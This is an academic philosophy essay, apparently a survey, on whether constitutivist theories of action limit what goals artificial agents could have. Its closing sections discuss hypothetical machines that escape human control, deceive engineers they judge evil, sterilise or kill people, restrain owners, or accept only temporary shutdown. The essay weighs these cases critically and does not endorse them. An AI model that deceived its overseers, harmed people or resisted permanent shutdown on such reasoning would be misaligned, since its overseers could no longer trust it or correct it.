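Jonathan Dancy asked why, on Velleman's view, a victim's screams would not count as a reason for the torturer to continue, since he learns from them exactly what he is doing. Velleman answered that knowing the effects of an action is different from being able to explain the action. He is right about the screams, but the torturer's hatred of his victim would explain much of what he does.

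In *How We Get Along*, Velleman argues that there are "rational pressures" towards ways of life with some of the features of a morality, including universality and transparency, but he does not claim that making sense requires anyone to be good. People find it easier to understand themselves if others understand them too, and this is easier if everyone follows familiar scenarios, such as buying something in a shop or consoling a friend. Honesty also helps, because it is simpler than keeping up a pretence.

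Pressures are weaker than requirements, and these act more on a community's way of life than on any one member's choices. Someone who lies to everyone may well find it hard to keep track of who he is. But the mafioso in G. A. Cohen's objection to Korsgaard has associates who share his code and understand him. Velleman could say that their way of life is under pressure to become more open to outsiders. Even if it is, the pressure may change nothing in the mafioso's lifetime, and his life makes sense in the meantime.

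### Katsafanas's first aim

Katsafanas agrees with the strategy of earlier constitutivists but thinks they had the wrong account of action. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas (2013) says the account must be minimal enough to be believable in its own right but substantial enough to yield conclusions about what to do. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) reasons that an aim sets a standard of success, so an aim shared by every action would allow every action to be assessed by the same standard. He argues that this standard has authority because agents cannot give up such aims.

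Katsafanas proposes two such aims, and the first is activity. He takes from Nietzsche the suspicion that unnoticed motives shape people's deliberation, by making some options attractive and keeping people from noticing others, so that thinking before you act does not guarantee that you control what you do. On his account, an agent is active in producing an action if she approves of it and would still approve if she knew more about the motives that produced it. Suppose a father punishes his son for lying, and approves of this because he thinks the boy should learn to be honest. If he would be ashamed to discover that he mainly wanted to impress his own father, who was watching, he was not fully active. Katsafanas thinks everyone who deliberates has this aim, because deliberating is trying to settle for oneself what to do.

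Self-understanding is a plausible thing to want, but it gives very little guidance about which ends to pursue, because a cruel man who knows exactly why he is cruel, and doesn't mind, easily meets the standard.

### Drives and the will to power

Katsafanas's argument relies mostly on the second aim, which he finds in Nietzsche's remarks about the will to power in *Deriving ethics from action* (Katsafanas, 2011). To will power, in his sense, is to seek and overcome resistance in the course of pursuing some other end, rather than to wish to dominate people. A climber who wants to reach the summit but would turn down a helicopter ride wills power. Katsafanas thinks that everyone who acts wills power, and he derives this from the structure of human drives.

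1. Drives motivate all human actions.
2. A drive seeks expression in a characteristic activity, and particular goals serve as occasions for that activity.
3. Someone who wants an activity for its own sake, and not just for its result, wants to meet and overcome the resistance that it involves.
4. So every human action aims, whatever else it aims at, at meeting and overcoming resistance.

The second step depends on a contrast between drives and ordinary desires. The desire to post a letter goes away once you have posted it. But a man with an aggressive drive may quarrel with his boss on Monday and with a referee on Saturday, and winning both quarrels does not leave him content. The boss and the referee are interchangeable because the drive is toward fighting itself. Schopenhauer had similarly observed that people who get what they want soon become bored and want something else.

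The third step is harder to accept. A woman who loves running knows that it will tire her, but she need not want to be tired, and she might be delighted to find that she could run just as far with half the effort. A man talking with an old friend seems to want the conversation for its own sake, not because it is difficult, although people who like crosswords do not want someone else to fill in the answers. A reviewer of *The Nietzschean Self*, Katsafanas's later book on Nietzsche's psychology, calls the claim that all human action aims at overcoming resistance "rather incredible".

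Katsafanas could reply that the resistance may be slight, and that people with nothing to overcome grow restless and look for something. They often do, but this suggests that people want some resistance in their lives, not that they seek it in everything they do, and a constitutive aim has to be present in every action. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the will to power*, questions whether actions have an aim of this kind. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, finds both Velleman's and Katsafanas's assumptions about agency implausible. He prefers to start from beliefs, desires and the instrumental principle, and tries to show that even these give people reasons to cooperate with others who cooperate.

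### Testing a value

If the derivation works, Katsafanas can use it to criticise values that people already hold. Nietzsche's target was a morality of compassion on which suffering is bad in itself and should be abolished. Struggling against resistance involves frustration and setbacks, which are kinds of suffering. Someone who seeks resistance in everything she does is therefore seeking some suffering, and if she also thinks that suffering is always to be avoided, part of what she aims at is bad by her own values. Since she cannot give up the aim, she should revise the value. The aim of activity would give her a further reason to revise it, because she might stop approving of her actions if she discovered that they come partly from a wish for struggle.

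A moderate could try to avoid Katsafanas's conclusion by saying that suffering is bad in itself but often worth enduring. He would answer that she treats resistance as something she must put up with to get what she wants, when it is part of what she wants. On his argument, she can still help people in pain, but she should not think a life better just because it contains less struggle. This is a claim about final ends, and people disagree about it.

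### What the two aims imply about ends

Velleman's standard depends on a person's character, so it might favour the cello for a musical woman and an evening of television for her brother. Katsafanas's standard ranks the cello higher for both, at least in one respect, because it offers more resistance to overcome. Other values also count, so his standard doesn't imply that they should do everything the hard way. The will to power also can't provide all of someone's ends, because she has to be trying to do something before anything can resist her.

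But the ranking does not take morality into account. A safecracker who moves on from village shops to banks ranks higher, and he may be as active as anyone else in Katsafanas's sense. Katsafanas uses the two aims to test values that people mostly get from elsewhere, and he expects that some familiar moral ones will need revision. He is not trying to derive ordinary morality. His position is coherent, but the two aims alone do not explain what is wrong with robbing banks.

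The standard may also not bind every agent. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains that Katsafanas wants to justify normative claims that apply to all agents, whatever their preferences, goals and characters. But the first step of his derivation concerns human beings. An agent without drives, perhaps an angel or a machine, might want various things, get them as easily as possible, and then stop. The idea of acting for a reason does not seem to exclude such an agent. Even if all human beings seek resistance, doing so might not be part of what makes something an action, just as trying to impress somebody would not be part of what makes a game chess even if every player happened to do it.

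Katsafanas answers by tying the standard to human agency. Humans have drives by nature and cannot choose to be without them, so the standard has authority over every human being, even though other kinds of agents could have existed. This may be enough for someone who wants to know how people should live, but it gives up the claim that the standard comes with action as such. The aim of activity is more likely to apply to every agent that deliberates, but it is also the one that a contented villain can satisfy.

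## Whether these arguments limit the goals of artificial agents

Katsafanas can limit his standard to human beings because he wants to know how people should live. Writers on AI, however, want to know what machines might do, and people may build machines whose motives are nothing like ours.

The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. He holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He finds it easy to conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. If agency limited what one can aim at, such machines might be impossible, or their intelligence might at least have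 to stay fairly low.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, and he adds that giving a machine a particular goal may be hard in practice. He also allows for exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs.

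For constitutivists, the most important point in Bostrom's argument is that it concerns intelligence rather than rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan brilliantly. Bostrom allows that there might be moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, but says a machine could still be a superb planner while lacking some faculty "constitutive of rationality proper".

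A constitutivist can say that a paperclip machine would be a defective agent, or no agent at all, without contradicting Bostrom. To contradict him, she would also have to say that the defect makes the machine worse at getting paperclips.

### The critics

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) counts behaviour as action if we can reasonably explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by physical causes. Suppose a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, answers that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to keep away from water. If it can routinely explain itself like this, the owner can regard it as an agent, even if she could also have predicted its behaviour from its program.

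Hooker then argues that reasons explain behaviour only if they are coherent. To be coherent, they must be reasons the agent could still rationally act on while supposing that everyone with the same reasons does the same. Someone who lies because it is convenient fails this test, as does Kant's borrower, who makes a false promise. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons don't explain the lie, and that the liar isn't really acting. He writes that "All actions are ethical" if they are truly free, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical.

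This is a very strong form of constitutivism, and it makes the problem of bad action worse than it was for Korsgaard. She can say that a liar acts defectively, but Hooker has to say that the liar doesn't act at all, even though people lie for convenience every day and their reasons seem to explain why.

Many actions also pass the test. Suppose a machine melts down cars because that yields more paperclips. If everyone with the same reason did the same, there would be even more paperclips, so its action passes. Hooker further argues that agents must respect one another's autonomy. If I override your plans for some reason, you could have the same reason to override mine, so I endorse interference with my own plans and, in effect, decide not to do what I have decided to do. But Hooker also thinks that plans are conditional, which is why I can drag you out of the path of a car you haven't seen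 without violating your autonomy. Every plan of the paperclip machine has the condition that nothing else would produce more paperclips. The machine could therefore agree, without contradiction, to let others melt it down whenever that condition failed.

Hooker's conclusion also restricts ends less than his title suggests. He thinks that ethics only tests whether reasons are coherent, and that designers could choose most of a machine's goals. He expects that some attempts to build autonomous machines will produce "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards against them. By his definition, the scoundrels would not be acting when they misbehaved, but they would still be clever, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that.

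Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, build a standard into intelligence instead of action. They respond to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to find out what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective. People sometimes want things that are pointless or harmful, so Wright and Sparks think a machine should assess ends for itself. They write that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine".

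Although their view sounds constitutivist, they do not derive the good reasons from the nature of intelligence or agency, and they explicitly do not ask for Kantian autonomy. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, take their model of good ends from Aristotle. They imagine Ebenezer, who neglects his relationships and all his other interests to make money. An assistant that followed his preferences would help him get richer, whereas an Aristotelian one would aim at the amount of money that suits a good human life. This is advice about which machines to build, and it would be unnecessary if an assistant that followed preferences like Ebenezer's were impossible.

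Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, makes the most modest claim. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but Kant used the word for the capacity to give oneself a law. Most writers on AI risk think no machine could rationally give itself a law, since changing its final goal would be a poor way to achieve that goal. Totschnig replies that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world and itself.

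Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that Totschnig thinks values would guide a machine's change of goal, and that he considers several possible sources for them. The machine might discover values as facts, values might be constitutive of intelligence, or the machine might conclude that all values are arbitrary. Totschnig would be a constitutivist only if he settled on the second view. Either way, a machine that changes its goal is no counterexample to Bostrom's claim that almost any goal is possible at a given level of intelligence, because that claim doesn't require a machine to keep the goal it has. Totschnig himself asks how confident we could be that a machine would choose a law that includes respect for human beings.

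Few writers have applied Korsgaard, Velleman or Katsafanas directly to which goals a machine could have, and recent work on neighbouring questions mostly avoids their stronger claims. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that language models could form maxims and that designers could align them within Kant's framework, but denies that AI systems are the kind of thing that has practical judgement. *Against Coercion* (2026) asks whether a digital agent could come to share human values of its own accord. It draws its criteria for agency, a set of functional capacities, from several mainstream theories without defending any one of them. An older precedent, *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), extends the ideas of Korsgaard and Velleman to groups by leaving out their more ambitious philosophical commitments, which a constitutivist would need in order to limit ends.

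### What a critic would have to show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if a machine can build a shell around a star to collect its energy, it makes no difference whether we call the machine intelligent or its ends reasonable. The same is true of the word "action", since the machine could build the shell even if Hooker denied that it was acting.

Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would remember to eat, and would do whatever science seemed likely to help. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, so Yudkowsky expects it to do at least as well as an equally intelligent being that made them for pay. He says he would be wrong if, for example, the machine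 could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this blind spot made it worse at planning.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come close to an objection of this kind. They argue that people who fear AI rely on two notions of intelligence. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill in reaching a given goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. It can supposedly work out that it will lose if someone switches it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

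Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that the machine may be able to think all of these things, and might even write better ethics papers than any human. But if its only final goal is paperclips, it has no motive to act on its conclusions or to change its goal, since doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips. Dung gives a similar reply to the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If that view is true, a machine that says killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips is not making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung does not find comforting.

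His reply holds as long as one settled goal controls everything the machine does, including its reflection on that goal. Dennis doubts that real machines will work this way. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so one might change its goal by mistake. Designers might also find strict maximising impractical and build machines that use other methods, and some of these machines could change their own goals deliberately. This makes goals less stable than Dung supposes, but it gives no reason to expect them to become moral.

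According to Dung, a critic must show that certain final goals are necessary for having or learning certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning offers some evidence that they are not. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize its score under a rule called a reward function. Researchers have trained systems to do well on very different reward functions, including badly designed ones. For example, some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly.

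Dung rightly calls these positive reasons tentative, since his examples are mostly narrow systems from 2016 to 2022. He leaves open whether designers could train a machine to handle a wide range of complex tasks with an equally wide range of rewards. Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, partly on the grounds that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If this were true of machines, it would be the kind of evidence Dung asks for, although Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

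More recent experiments use richer goals than a game score. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes experiments with rival constitutions, which are written principles for an AI model to follow. One, based on Kant, gives persons an inviolable standing and requires norms to be universal. Another, based on Aristotle, tells the model to pursue excellence and have a sense of its own worth. A third, based on Aristotle's notorious account of natural subordinates, leaves the model's ultimate goals to human beings. The researchers treat the source of a model's ends as something they can vary, as Dung would expect. But all these constitutions draw on recognisable human ethics, so the comparison cannot show whether an equally capable model could care only about paperclips.

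### Means-end reasoning as a skill and as a norm

Korsgaard seems to have an argument that would undermine Bostrom's starting point. He begins with an agent that is good at finding means, and asks which ends it could have. In 1997 she argued that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. If she is right, and if her argument applies to Bostrom's agent, then no agent's rationality could consist entirely in taking the means to whatever ends it happens to have.

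Korsgaard's argument does not apply to Bostrom's claim, because Bostrom is describing a skill and Korsgaard a norm. Howard, who refuses his injections, might be an excellent planner who foresees every symptom and knows the quickest way to get treated. Korsgaard wants to know what makes his refusal irrational. Bostrom wants to know what a system could bring about, which doesn't depend on whether it would be a mistake for the system to do something else, just as a chess program can find a checkmate without being obliged to play it.

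*“Superintelligence” as Caricature* (2026) argues that Bostrom's claims are much better understood as claims about what Aristotle called *deinotēs*, or cleverness, which is the capacity to attain whatever goal one assumes. Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom, which also requires good ends. Someone who keeps the word "intelligence" for practical wisdom can reject Bostrom's thesis as he words it, but will probably have to accept the same thesis about cleverness.

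Korsgaard could reply that something has to keep the machine committed to its end, because it would make very few paperclips if it gave them up whenever another project came along. That is true, but a mechanism could do this as well as a norm could. On Korsgaard's account, even people must already be disposed to take the means to their ends. Bostrom has in mind a machine with that disposition and no grasp of any norm. Korsgaard's argument would count against his view if nothing could pursue a long project without willing its maxims as universal laws. That would be a claim about capability, but Wallace's book burner seems able to pursue such a project with an ordinary plan.

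She might also say that the machine would not be acting, which would make it like Enoch's shmagent. Ferrero could disregard a shmagent that took no part in reasoning, but that would be harder for people living alongside such a machine.

### The paperclip machine

Suppose that a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and that it is about to take a hospital apart for the steel.

For Korsgaard, the machine is an agent only if it can step back from its goal and decide whether to act on it. If it can't, her standards do not apply to it. If it can, it might adopt the principle of doing whatever produces the most paperclips, and be content for everyone else to adopt it too. Like Gibbard's Caligula, it would then pass the test of universality. Korsgaard could say that its obsession dominates it without governing it, but this is harder to say of a machine than of a man, because the machine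 may contain nothing else for the obsession to dominate. She would have to rely on her argument that reasons are public, so that the patients' reasons to stay alive are also reasons for the machine. If that argument works, the machine is acting badly, but it will still destroy the hospital unless recognising those reasons also moves it to stop.

The paperclip machine can meet Velleman's standard more easily. "Dismantling the hospital, because I make paperclips" fully explains its action, without the puzzle Nora would have faced if she had accepted the wine. The machine may lack any drive to understand itself, in which case Velleman would not count it as a full-blooded agent. If it has the drive, paperclips can remain its only final goal, because Velleman does not think of the constitutive aim as an end. Its life would then make more sense than most people's. The pressures Velleman describes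 towards honesty and familiar ways of living would have little effect on it, because they come from living among others who need to understand us, and a powerful enough machine might not need anyone's understanding.

Katsafanas need not claim that the machine aims at overcoming resistance. Its goal is to have paperclips, and it would accept them if someone else delivered them. Giving it a drive towards the activity of making paperclips might make matters worse, because it would then welcome the obstacles that people put in its way. The machine could also achieve activity, the other aim that Katsafanas attributes to agents. It could learn from its own code that its designers had given it this goal by accident, and approve of dismantling the hospital as much as before.

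### Whether a Kantian machine would be safe

Even if engineers built a machine that acted on the moral law, it might still endanger humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, warns that rational beings could converge on values that do not favour humans. A superintelligence might discover some cosmic purpose to which we are irrelevant, and reluctantly set us aside. Kant's own morality offers more protection, since it requires respect for every rational being, including us.

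D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a machine could follow a respectable morality and still threaten human survival. Deontological theories, including Kant's, hold that our duties do not rest mainly on the good consequences of our actions. D'Alessandro discusses moderate versions, on which reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Having a child creates someone who will suffer as well as enjoy life, so on these versions it is wrong unless the enjoyment greatly outweighs the suffering. A machine that accepted this argument might expect people to use it to create enormous numbers of new beings, perhaps by settling other galaxies. To avoid taking part, it might persuade people to stop having children, or sterilise them. If it aimed only to minimise its own future wrongs, it might kill them.

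Kant's theory is stricter and includes a duty never to murder, so it seems to rule out the worst of this. But D'Alessandro finds a possible exception in Korsgaard's 1986 interpretation of Kant. She proposed special principles for dealing with evil, which permit lying to a would-be murderer when behaving morally "would make you a tool of evil". A machine convinced that creating people is a terrible wrong might regard its owners as evil too, and treat disabling them as self-defence.

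Disabling humanity is far more extreme than lying to a murderer, and the machine would first have to accept that having children is wrong, which most people do not. But the permission to lie is worrying in itself, because engineers who want to know what a machine intends will partly rely on what it tells them, and this one would think itself entitled to deceive them if it judged that they were doing evil. The engineers can't solve this by adding an absolute ban on serious harm. As D'Alessandro points out, almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a machine that strictly obeyed the ban could do nothing.

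Hooker is more hopeful, because he thinks that ethical machines would never oppress us. But he also holds that coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour does not violate anyone's autonomy, because unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. He has in mind an owner who stops a robot from wrecking the furniture. If this principle holds for all agents, a robot could restrain its owner on the same ground. Hooker expects an ethical robot to let its owner power it down for repairs, but he thinks it would be wrong to throw the robot out merely because it was obsolete. If he is right, people who regretted building a Kantian machine would be entitled to switch it off temporarily for repairs, but not permanently.
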